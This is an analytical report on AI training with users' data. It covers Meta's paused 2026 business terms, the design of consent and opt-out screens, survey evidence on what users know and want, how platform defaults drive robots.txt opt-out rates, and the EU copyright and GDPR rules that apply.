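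Nieman Lab, Harvard University's journalism publication, first reported Meta's new commercial terms on 15 October 2026, fifteen days before they were due to take effect. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the clauses Nieman Lab found. Under the terms, businesses would authorise Meta to crawl websites associated with their products or services, and to create "test credentials" for access. Meta could then use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. A business that disagreed would have to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes".

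The clause didn't mention AI. Readers had to infer this use from the word "train" and from Meta's general terms, which list "AI at Meta" among its products. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Nieman Lab that the clause clearly gave Meta permission to train on anything on news publishers' sites. He added that the credentials would technically let Meta sign up as a fake user to get behind a registration wall. Matt Topic, a media lawyer, was less sure a court would enforce such a provision but advised publishers to assume it would. Benjamin Sobel of the University of Wisconsin compared the arrangement to tying, competition law's term for selling one product only to customers who also take another.

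Meta denied that it was planning anything new. Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted in ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), said the update would let Meta pull accurate information about products for sale on other websites, and was "not about scraping news sites". This purpose is plausible, since advertisements need current prices. Meta also said it was only consolidating language from several older documents, and that site owners could still block its crawlers with robots.txt, a file that gives a website's instructions to automated visitors.

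The terms allowed far more than their purpose required. Businesses could rely on robots.txt to opt out only as long as Meta chose to respect it. Extracts from Ars Technica in Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026) include Meta's statement that it had no plans to use the terms as grounds for ignoring the file, and publishers' worry that it might change its mind. Meta could change its plans without anyone's agreement, and a business that had accepted the contract would then have little basis for objecting.

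*Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026) suggests that Meta wants written permission because the terms would protect it if it lost arguments about fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. American courts have so far given mixed answers on whether fair use covers AI training. Heer's explanation is more likely than the Association of American Publishers' argument that Meta, by seeking permission, implicitly admitted that it needed it, because careful lawyers often collect permissions they don't think they need.

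The backlash was quick. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents American publishers, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". In *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, Tameez (2026) gives Nieman Lab's timeline of what followed. On 16 October Meta removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products". On 23 October it postponed the start date from 30 October to 20 November. On 28 October it promised to consult publishers first, and on 5 November it paused the terms indefinitely and took down the preview.

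*Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* (Manic, 2026) notes that after Meta removed "train", the revised clause still contained "develop". Meta uses generative AI to make advertisements, so a right to develop its advertising products could still plausibly include training the models behind them. The pause also did not return every business to a contract without crawling. The commercial terms of March 2024 have no crawling clause, but Meta's separate terms for advertisers do. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that the advertiser terms remain in force and allow crawling for purposes that include training. They don't cover the baker if she has never advertised, but they may cover her competitor who bought a week of Instagram ads.

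Outside pressure probably influenced Meta more than second thoughts did. On 28 October a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, and a Brazilian court also blocked them. On 30 October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether Meta was abusing a dominant position, citing concern that businesses would have no choice about whether or how Meta used their content. The investigation also covers the existing terms, and initial evidence-gathering is due to run until January 2027 (CMA, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms*, 2026). The CMA has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

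This episode reverses the usual pattern, in which AI companies exclude organisations' data from training and include individuals' data. The likely reason is again bargaining power, because a newspaper or bakery that relies on Facebook and Instagram to reach readers or customers can't easily leave. But the publishers, unlike individual Copilot users, had trade associations, lawyers and their own newspapers, and Meta backed down within three weeks.

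### Comparing the four designs

Anthropic gave the clearest notice and made the option to refuse easiest to reach, yet its screen best fits the description of deceptive design because it emphasized one button, and users who pressed it also answered a second question. GitHub's switch involves less visual steering, but users can miss the choice entirely. Meta's European notices fall somewhere between the two. Under all three designs, a careful reader could refuse without much trouble, but anyone who presses whichever button closes the message has their data included in training.

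The business terms belong in a lower category because the only choice they offered was to leave. The scores below are judgements about each design as the company first introduced it.

| Design | Notice | Preselection | Effort to refuse | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pop-up, 2025 | Good: on screen, with a deadline | Poor: toggle already on | Low: switch it off, then press Accept | None |
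| Meta's European notices, 2025 | Fairly good: in the app and by email | Poor: included unless the person objects | Moderate: follow a link and submit a form | None stated |
| GitHub Copilot, 2026 | Fair: blog posts 30 days ahead | Poor: setting already on | Low for those who know about it: change one setting | None |
| Meta's business terms, 2026 (paused) | Poor: a contract clause that didn't mention AI | Worst: permission included, with no setting to change | Very high: no way to refuse within the contract | Severe: stop using Meta's products for business |

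## What users know about training and whether they want it

Most users surveyed in Germany did not remember Meta's notices a few weeks after they were sent. In June 2025, just after the training began, the Gallup Institute questioned 1,000 people there who used Facebook or Instagram at least once a month. The privacy campaign group noyb commissioned the survey and reported the results in *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email.

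Altogether, 73% had heard of Meta's plans, more than remembered its notices, so many users probably learned about the training from the news or from friends. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60. As noyb points out, a company that gets less press coverage than Meta could expect even fewer of its users to know about such plans.

Some of noyb's other claims go beyond the data. It accuses Meta of making sure that fewer than half of users saw the warnings, but Gallup measured what people remembered. Someone can read a notification, decide that she doesn't mind and forget it within a month. noyb also estimates that 68.5 million of Meta's 274 million users in the EU never heard about the change. The survey's 27% would make that 74 million, and both figures are reliable only if people elsewhere in the EU were as well informed as people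 in Germany.

### Chatbot users who don't know they can refuse

Knowing about training is of limited use to users who don't know they can refuse it. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) asked about knowledge of both training and the option to refuse. In June and July 2024, they recruited 3,270 British adults who resembled the population in age, gender and ethnicity through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of them made up the final sample.

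The survey asked whether the chatbot's parent company used people's inputs to build a new version that gave better responses, and then whether users could opt out.

| Answer | The company uses inputs to build a better version | Users can opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35.8% | 14.1% |
| No | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| Don't know | 53.8% | 76.5% |

At most two in five of the people who knew about the training knew they could refuse it, even if everyone who knew about the opt-out also knew about the training.

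Some of the "no" answers may have been right. Anthropic did not train Claude on chats without permission in 2024, and two-thirds of the participants used chatbots at work, where a business account might have protected them. The correct answer about opting out also depends on the provider. King and colleagues read company policies a year later and found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta. But 93% of the British sample used ChatGPT, which had an opt-out. The most common answer to both questions was "I don't know", which shows a lack of knowledge whatever the provider's policy. Some people who answered "yes" may have been guessing. About seven in ten participants had a university degree, so British chatbot users as a whole may have known less than these figures suggest.

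The figures are more than two years old. The 14.1% was measured in mid-2024, and the share today could be higher or lower. Press coverage of Meta's European notices, Anthropic's pop-up and GitHub's new default may since have taught people about opting out, but chatbots have also spread to people who are less interested in technology than the early users were.

### What people think the switch does

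More recent evidence suggests that many people don't understand the opt-out even when someone describes it to them. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (July 2026), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues studied 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant imagined talking to a new chatbot about a problem such as anxiety, and considered four of nine privacy controls. One of the nine was a training opt-out, described as control over "whether or not your conversations are used to train the chatbot's AI model". Participants rated how each control would affect their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel, and explained their ratings in writing.

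The training opt-out ranked last of the nine controls for perceived protection. The odds of a participant giving it a higher rating were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. This compares one control with another, so it doesn't show that people would feel safer without an opt-out. Participants' written answers help explain the low ratings. One participant was unsure whether the information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot", and another said they didn't know enough about training to make an informed decision. The researchers add that many participants hadn't considered that companies might train on their conversations by default until they read the description.

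These participants were probably more attentive than ordinary users, because the researchers asked them to pick the correct definition of each control from a list and excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. Many of those who remained could presumably recognise what a training opt-out was without knowing what would happen to their words if they left training on. A one-sentence label evidently did not give many of them the clear information that *Orange România* requires.

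Other participants understood the control but disliked its confirmation that the company could profit from their conversations. Twenty-four of them objected that the company was getting something valuable from their distress without paying for it. Because the switch confirmed this was possible, being able to turn off training didn't fully resolve their objection.

### Whether people want their data used

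In the Gallup survey, 7% of users wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, 66% did not, and 27% did not care. Men were more willing than women (10% versus 4%).

noyb, which sponsored the survey, had a large stake in what it found. By the time it published the results, noyb had sent Meta a formal demand to stop and was considering a class action. It calculated that damages of €500 per user would total about €137 billion. It also wanted evidence of what users reasonably expect, which affects whether Meta may rely on legitimate interest. This doesn't mean Gallup's numbers are wrong, and the finding that 73% of users had heard of the plans helps Meta. But noyb, as a campaign group, had good reason to put the smallest number in its headline.

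The 7% figure depends heavily on the word "want". Few people actively want a company to use their data for anything, but many might allow it. A defender of the default could add the 27% who didn't care and accurately report that a third of users had no objection. People may also have taken "personal data" to include their private messages, although Meta announced that it would train on public posts and conversations with its AI. These problems make the 7% a poor guide to how many people would say yes if Meta asked them. They affect the 66% less, because opponents would be a minority only if the wording had misled about a quarter of them.

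The sample is a smaller concern. noyb (2025) describes the participants as representative and relies on their number for statistical accuracy. With 1,000 people chosen at random, chance would move the 7% by less than two points in either direction. But Gallup drew its participants from people who had joined its online panel, not from all users. Gallup and mhw's *Journalismus, Politik & Vertrauen* (2024), a survey on the same panel, claims to represent only Austrians who are active online. That limit hardly matters here, because Facebook and Instagram users are online anyway. A more likely bias is that people who join a polling panel are less protective of their data than people who don't, in which case the survey would understate opposition.

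### How much it matters to be asked

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 300 American ChatGPT users, asking for consent made little difference to how acceptable they found a given use of their data. This suggests that lack of permission is not their main objection.

Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which some organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user was asked for consent before the collection, only notified of it, or told nothing. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100, and the 9,000 ratings averaged 37.6.

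| Change to the scenario | Effect on the rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Notice only, instead of a request for consent | −0.37 (not significant) |
| No notice, instead of a request for consent | −4.15 |
| Personal identifiers left in, instead of removed | −2.03 |
| Chats not anonymised, instead of anonymised | −1.36 |
| Purpose is training future AI models, instead of improving users' experience | −0.38 (not significant) |

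The gap between notice and consent is small and could easily be due to chance. Given the standard error, asking for consent probably adds less than two points over notice alone. The published table includes a test statistic that would make this gap highly significant, but it looks like a misprint because it is inconsistent with the estimate and the p-value beside it.

This result complicates the case against default-on training. It suggests that people resent secrecy, and that telling them what a company is doing removes most of the resentment that asking for consent would remove. Companies also have little reason to describe training as "improving the experience", because participants rated the two purposes almost the same.

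The experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect the difference, though. Participants read that the user had been asked for consent, but not how she answered, so anyone who imagined her refusing or clicking past the request had no reason to rate that scenario more highly. The ratings also barely changed when an insurance company received the chats instead of a hospital, or when the purpose was personalised advertising instead of research into AI's risks to society. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may regard any sharing of their chats as a problem, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions people care about. Participants may also have stopped noticing the details while reading 30 nearly identical paragraphs. And the scenarios involved passing chats to an organisation, whereas most of the disputed settings let the company that runs the chatbot train on them.

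The same participants were more willing to share their chat history when they stood to gain. Asked whether they would give chatbots access to it in exchange for more personalised answers, they averaged 62.9 on a scale where 50 is neutral. For access to their email, the average was 16.6. The first figure offers only limited support for the view that training is a fair exchange, because a chatbot that remembers a user's earlier questions benefits her much more directly than a future model trained on data from millions of strangers.

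### Saying yes without reading

Asking people for permission doesn't ensure that they think about the answer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied this in *Opting In?* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs her money.

WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes five earlier experiments by the same researchers, each with roughly 200 to 300 people playing for $1 to $6. Players who thought their decisions would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

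The 2026 study added a consent process. In its first experiment, the researchers varied whether participants could opt into training and whether they could read how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, but most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played much like people who didn't know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on a detailed explanation as on a brief one, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount.

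Treiman and colleagues conclude that information about training changes behaviour only when people engage with it. It's hard to be sure of the cause, because participants chose whether to read the information, and those who read it may also care more about fairness. In the earlier experiments, researchers told players about the training and their behaviour changed, which makes it more plausible that the information itself changes behaviour.

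This suggests that an opt-in would not settle the matter. Someone who clicks yes without reading has performed the affirmative act that the GDPR requires, but in the game, people who didn't read behaved as if they had never heard of the training. Longer notices seem unlikely to help, given the second experiment.

The high rate of agreement also contrasts with noyb's 7%, perhaps partly because people readily agree to things they wouldn't say they wanted. The stakes were also low, since participants had already joined a study where they expected researchers to use their decisions, and a choice about a few dollars reveals much less than a conversation about depression. The experiments therefore can't show how many chatbot users would opt in, but they suggest that many of those who did would not have read the explanation.

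### Why people who object leave the setting on

Far fewer people seem to use the training opt-out than object to training. Among participants shown this type of control by Kwesi and colleagues, 14% reported having used it in emotional conversations. Each participant saw four of the nine controls, so roughly 157 people saw this one and about 22 reported using it. The true figure for similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 19%. This isn't a general opt-out rate for chatbots, because it is self-reported, covers only emotional conversations and includes people whose chatbot may not have offered the control. The study also excluded people who avoid discussing feelings with a chatbot, perhaps because of privacy concerns.

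One interpretation, which has some merit, is that people exaggerate their concern in surveys and show what they really want by leaving the setting unchanged. Among Tran and colleagues' participants, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. Someone who says in a survey that she opposes training, but knows about the setting and never changes it, probably doesn't mind very much.

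Not opting out shows a preference only if people know they can opt out. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 86% of users either didn't know whether they could opt out or thought they couldn't, so their failure to opt out isn't evidence that they approved. People also can't easily tell which provider would treat their data as they wish. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offer this as one reason why people's data sharing differs from their stated preferences.

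Others know about the controls but don't trust them. Kwesi and colleagues classified 59 of their 354 participants (one in six) as deeply resigned, meaning they thought no control could give meaningful protection. One pointed out that deleting a Facebook account doesn't force the company to delete its own copy of the data. Such a person may leave training on because turning it off seems pointless, so some users evidently do merely acquiesce.

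Many users protect themselves in ways the company's settings don't record. About half of Grosse and Ebert's participants said they either kept sensitive information out of their chats or always edited it first. They may have overestimated their caution, since a question about coping with depression discloses a health problem even if it contains no name. Still, a user who has removed everything she minds sharing may see no need to look for an opt-out setting.

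A few people leave altogether. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) found that contributors to the photography site Unsplash left at a higher rate if their pictures had been included in an AI training dataset. Because this is observed behaviour, the usual doubts about surveys don't apply. But photographers may see image generators as competitors, which would give them a stronger reason to leave than most chatbot users have.

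Among Kwesi and colleagues' participants, 46% of those who saw the option to delete a conversation had used it for emotional chats, more than three times the share for the training opt-out. So people who confide in chatbots do protect their privacy when they understand the control and can see its effect. This doesn't prove that they object to training, because many were hiding their conversations from someone at home. One worried about a "snoopy spouse", and opting out of training wouldn't hide a chat from a spouse.

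## How defaults change the share who take part

Most people keep the option a company has preselected. Researchers call this the default effect, and it makes a low opt-out rate hard to interpret, because perhaps equally few users would have turned training on if it had been off by default.

### Why people keep a default

Defaults affect participation partly because opting out takes effort. Someone who objects to Meta's training has to find and submit a form, and may give up along the way. But effort explains little when refusing takes one extra tap, as it did in Claude's pop-up. Inattention probably explains more. A person who doesn't know a setting exists can't decide whether to change it, and three-quarters of the chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's British survey didn't know whether they could opt out.

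People may also take a default as advice. A woman who opens Gemini's settings and finds Keep Activity on might assume that Google picked the option that suits most users. That assumption is reasonable when whoever set the default is acting in her interest, such as an employer who enrols new staff in a decent pension, but less reasonable when the company that chose the setting also wants the data.

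A user who keeps the default because it looks like advice has come fairly close to accepting it, while one who gives up on a tedious opt-out form still objects, though not strongly enough to finish it.

Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reviews earlier research on defaults, including the best-known paper on organ donation, Johnson and Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). That paper found that defaults strongly influence choices. Cookie notices are a closer parallel to AI training. In field studies, Utz and colleagues (2019) found that preselected options, visual nudges and a notice's position on the screen all changed how visitors responded. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that most notices that companies supply to websites failed minimal legal requirements. Some notices register consent before the visitor has chosen anything. The share of visitors who "consent"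 to cookies therefore depends heavily on who designed the notice.

### A test on 3.4 million websites

The closest test of defaults in AI training involves websites. A site's owner can ask AI developers not to train on its pages, usually with a line in robots.txt. For most sites, the company that hosts the site or supplies its software generates this file. Some of these companies include the opt-out by default, while others add it only if the owner asks. Lawenda, a researcher at the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center in Poland, used this difference to compare the two defaults.

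Lawenda used the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl, a web archive that is the main source of web data for AI training. In October 2026 a crawler visited every domain, and 3,445,751 sites responded. The crawler collected each site's robots.txt file, the code at the top of its home page and a few other files where owners can state their wishes. A site counted as opting out if, for example, it barred a named AI crawler from all its pages or included the line "ai-train=no". Sites that barred every crawler did not count, since their owners may only have wanted to stay out of search engines.

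Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda then worked out who had written each opt-out by comparing the files with known suppliers' templates and grouping identical files. The rate varied far more between suppliers than between countries.

| Supplier | If the owner does nothing | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
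| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | The site opts out | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a shop platform (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian sites) | The site opts out | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites | The site doesn't opt out | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | The site doesn't opt out | 0.19% |

About 95% of IdoSell's shopkeepers have AI training turned off, while 99.8% of Squarespace's customers have it turned on. The two groups may well differ in their views, but hardly by that much. It is much more likely that most people in both groups left the setting as they found it, whatever they thought of AI training.

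Shoptet's help pages describe separate controls for search, AI answers and AI training. The defaults allow search, disallow training and leave AI answers unset. A trial shop opened in November 2026 had these values preselected. About 1% of Shoptet shops carry a line permitting every use. The other shops without the opt-out have no line at all, and a crawler can't tell whether their owners removed it.

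One supplier's decision can also create a difference between countries that looks like a difference in attitudes to AI. The Czech opt-out rate is about five times Germany's, but a single template produces 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's. In Lawenda's statistical models, the platforms account for 90% of the difference between the two countries.

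Nobody assigned owners to platforms at random, so this was not an experiment. The method also exaggerates the gap somewhat. Lawenda identified shops partly by their robots.txt files, so a merchant who replaced the whole file dropped out of the platform's total, which makes merchants seem more likely to keep the default than they are. Cloudflare's customers can block AI crawlers in its network without changing those files, so more of them refuse than the table shows. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole difference between 2% and 60%.

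Another reason for caution is that some Shoptet shop owners may change the opt-out line later. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the line appeared on 23 of them between August and mid-September 2026, so their owners had less than three months to change it before the crawler arrived. But IdoSell had documented its own switch by February 2026, and nearly all its shops still carried the opt-out in October.

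The national rates are probably too low, because Common Crawl respects robots.txt and so tends to miss sites that block its crawler. To measure the error, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's public register. Of those that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, which means the list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Platform defaults produced 71% of opt-outs on the list but only 30% in the random sample, which doesn't support the claim that platforms produce most opt-outs in Slovakia. The correction doesn't change the effect of defaults within each platform.

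### Delegated consent

Lawenda calls an opt-out that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". The term is slightly confusing, since the signal is a refusal, and "delegated" suggests that owners asked the platform to decide, which most presumably didn't. But it does point to a real problem with counting these signals, because an apparent choice by thousands of owners may be one choice by a company.

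After removing trivial differences between files, Lawenda found opt-outs apparently written by site owners themselves on only 0.23% to 0.44% of the sites that responded, and software may have generated some of those. The other owners are not necessarily content, since some may never have heard of the option and others may want their sites to appear in AI search and fear that an opt-out would prevent it.

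Sites on Tranco, a ranking of the million or so most popular websites, opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as unranked sites, depending on the country. Of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, 31% opted out. Owners of popular sites may have more valuable content to protect, but they are also more likely to employ someone who knows about robots.txt. Businesses that buy chatbots are similarly more likely than individual users to have someone who knows how to opt out.

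The platforms' defaults at least favour the owner. Veatch's argument about organ donation also applies here, since an owner who would have agreed to training loses little if the platform wrongly opts her out. She could lose more if the default also hid her shop from AI assistants that send it customers. Shoptet reduces this risk by treating search and training separately. Its approach also shows that a company can choose a protective default without making users give up a service they want.

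Lawenda describes three ways for a platform to handle the choice. It can opt everyone out and tell them how to change the setting, which protects the most sites. It can ask each site owner during sign-up, which gives the best evidence of what the owner wants. Or it can set no default, which leaves the decision to owners, most of whom never make it. For consent to AI training, asking during sign-up is the best design, because the company then has an answer from each person.

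None of these designs helps people who write on somebody else's site. A site's owner often holds no copyright in what visitors post there, but the owner's robots.txt file still covers it. Newton-Rex (2024) makes a similar complaint about copies in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*. A photographer can opt out her own website, but not an advertisement elsewhere that uses her photograph.

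### What a website's opt-out means in EU copyright law

EU copyright law sets a different default from the GDPR. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rightholder has "expressly reserved" that use. For online material, an appropriate reservation is one that machines can read. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify these reservations and comply with them.

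A website owner who says nothing hasn't consented to the copying. The law permits it without her consent unless she opts out. If a crawler collects a blog post that contains personal data, the developer also needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and the lack of an opt-out in robots.txt doesn't provide one.

Courts are still working out what counts as a valid reservation. In *Kneschke v LAION*, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had built a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, paired with descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check it against its description. The agency's terms barred automated programs from the site. On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg rejected his appeal. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the court held that the text and data mining exception covered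 the download, and that Kneschke had not shown that the agency's plain-English terms were machine-readable in the second half of 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph.

The court ruled only on the check that LAION ran while preparing its dataset, and left open whether the exception covers the training of generative models. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains that the court required a reservation that software could interpret and act on automatically, judged by the technology of the time. Language models can now read ordinary terms of use, so a court might decide differently about a download made in 2025. Few owners would benefit directly, though, because by Lawenda's estimate fewer than one site in a thousand has such an opt-out in its terms.

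Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case in September 2026. A few days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges were poised to refer the case to the CJEU. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the decision date.

The Court of Justice of the European Union already has one case about generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google used its news articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the opinion that Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising on the case, delivered on 3 November 2026. Szpunar advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, which he considers hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained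 on Like Company's articles. But he adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

Szpunar is more generous to website owners on opt-outs than the Hamburg court was to Kneschke. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, along with Google-Extended, the label Google lets sites use in that file to refuse AI training. Even terms of use could suffice if current crawlers reliably understand them. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun deliberating, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

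Google had also argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar rejected this argument. Szpunar's reasoning concerns articles that Gemini retrieves to answer a question, and he treats training separately. Still, he distinguishes between a use the law allows and a use the publisher has agreed to, and AI companies often blur that distinction when they describe an opt-out as a choice.

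No court has settled whether a platform's default counts as a reservation by the owner. The Hamburg court attributed the stock agency's restriction to Kneschke because the agency was his licensee under a contract. A shop platform also has a contract with its merchants, but it writes the same line for thousands of them and may hold no licence to their work. An AI developer could argue that a merchant who has never seen the line hasn't "expressly" reserved anything. Privacy campaigners make essentially the same argument against default consent, so a developer that relied on it would have trouble explaining why an untouched setting in its own chatbot should count as a user's choice.

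### When people make the choice themselves

Asking people to choose avoids much of this difficulty, because nobody has to guess what silence means. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Their answers would be the best available measure of what website owners want when asked, but Lawenda's crawler couldn't see them because Cloudflare blocks crawlers inside its own network.

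According to Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns against opt-out schemes, Cloudflare reported in July 2024 that 85.2% of customers who took action on AI crawlers blocked them, while 10% allowed them. Among the million most popular sites that Cloudflare handled, only 2.98% blocked AI bots at the time. Customers who take action are more likely to object than those who don't, so the 85.2% figure can't be applied to all website owners. Still, most customers who made a choice refused, which the low overall rate doesn't show.

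However, website data can't predict what chatbot users would choose. A publisher may refuse training because it fears that a chatbot will replace its website. Players in Treiman and colleagues' money game had little to lose, and most agreed to training. If ChatGPT showed users a screen that made them choose, with no default, most might agree or most might refuse.

### The opt-out rates that companies keep private

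The most useful number for this debate would be the share of chatbot users who have turned training off. Newton-Rex wrote in 2024 that companies running opt-outs generally don't share such figures. The exception he gives is AudioSparx, a music library where only 10% of members opted out of a deal allowing Stability AI to train on their recordings.

Newton-Rex contrasts this with a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% of whom said that AI developers must ask permission before using copyrighted work. He concludes that people don't realise they can opt out, which is probably true of many. When the online teaching platform Udemy gave its instructors a limited period to opt out of AI training, the technology site 404 Media reported that many learned of the period only after it had ended. But the comparison with AudioSparx is weaker than it looks,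 because the poll covered different people and a musician can believe that developers must ask permission and still be happy to accept a deal.

The closest figure for chatbots is the 14% in Kwesi and colleagues' study, which covers only emotional conversations. The rate among all users could be lower or higher.

AI companies can measure opt-outs without surveys. OpenAI and Google can count the accounts that have training turned off, and Meta can count the objections it has received in Europe. A low opt-out rate alone would not show that users agree, because people also keep defaults for other reasons. But a company could also report how many users had opened the menu containing the setting, and how many of those turned training off. If 3% of all users had opted out, but half of those who had opened the menu, that would suggest that many others would refuse if they knew about the setting.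 However, people who look for a privacy menu are already more likely to object.

Anthropic is especially well placed to measure the default effect because it reversed its own default in 2025. It could compare the share of users who allowed training under the old setting with the share who left it on under the new one. The change in terms and the publicity around it would complicate the comparison, but many of the same people would have faced both defaults. If most of them declined to turn training on and then left it on a few months later, the second figure would be very weak evidence of what they wanted.

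The lack of published opt-out rates favours the companies. They can point out that users are free to refuse, but they don't have to reveal how few do, and outsiders can't check whether a clearer notice or a simpler form makes any difference. Regulators have reason to ask for these figures, especially those from before and after a design change.

### How many silent users might object

Even without knowing the actual opt-out rate, one can calculate the minimum number of objectors among users who do nothing at different possible rates. Suppose 66 of 100 users don't want the company to train on their data, the share in noyb's German survey. Assume also that everyone who opts out is an objector, which is the most favourable assumption for the company. If five users opt out, at least 61 of the remaining 95 are objectors, or 64%. If 20 opt out, at least 46 of the remaining 80 are objectors, or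 57.5%.

In general, if a share *u* of users is unwilling and a share *r* has opted out, the share of silent users who are unwilling is at least:

(*u* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

This is a minimum because some people who opted out might not have minded training much, and each of them means one more objector among the users who did not opt out. With 66% of users unwilling, the opt-out rate would have to reach 32% before objectors could make up as few as half of the rest. That is more than twice the rate that Kwesi and colleagues' participants reported.

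The calculation assumes that the survey and the opt-out rate describe the same population at the same time, that the survey includes people who have already opted out, and that respondents who said they were unwilling meant it. The first assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because the survey asked German users of Facebook and Instagram about Meta. Respondents may also have overstated their concerns, so the table includes lower levels of opposition.

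| Share of all users who are unwilling | 5% opt out | 10% opt out | 20% opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 64% | 62% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 47% | 44% | 37.5% |
| 33% | 29% | 26% | 16% |

If the survey is roughly right, a company that treats silence as agreement is wrong about most of its silent users at any of these opt-out rates. If only a third of users were unwilling, the company could be right about most of its silent users, but with 5% opting out, it would still be training on the data of at least 28 in every 100 users against their wishes.

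## Training without consent in Europe: the legitimate interest test

EU law doesn't always require a company to get people's consent before training AI on their data, even if they would have refused. Google, LinkedIn, Meta and GitHub all rely on legitimate interest as the legal basis for at least some of their AI training in Europe. They have to show that they have a good reason to use the data and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

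The GDPR does not allow a company to treat a user's failure to opt out as consent. A company that relies on legitimate interest instead can present the opt-out as a safeguard, since it lets people who object to the training avoid it. A three-step test determines whether that safeguard is good enough.

### The three steps

The test comes from Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies in the EU, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how the test applies to AI models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in response on 17 December 2024, sets out three conditions, all of which a company must meet.

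First, the company needs an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative. The board says that developing a chatbot to assist users, for example, can qualify.

Second, the use of personal data must be necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would work as well. A company fails this step if it could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data. The board also tells regulators to pay particular attention to how much personal data the company uses.

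The third step is a balancing test, which weighs the company's interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses, including their interest in keeping control of that data. The outcome depends partly on how private the data is, what harm could follow, and whether people could reasonably expect the use. A company can't create that expectation just by meeting its legal duty to inform people, and a mention of AI training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily create it either.

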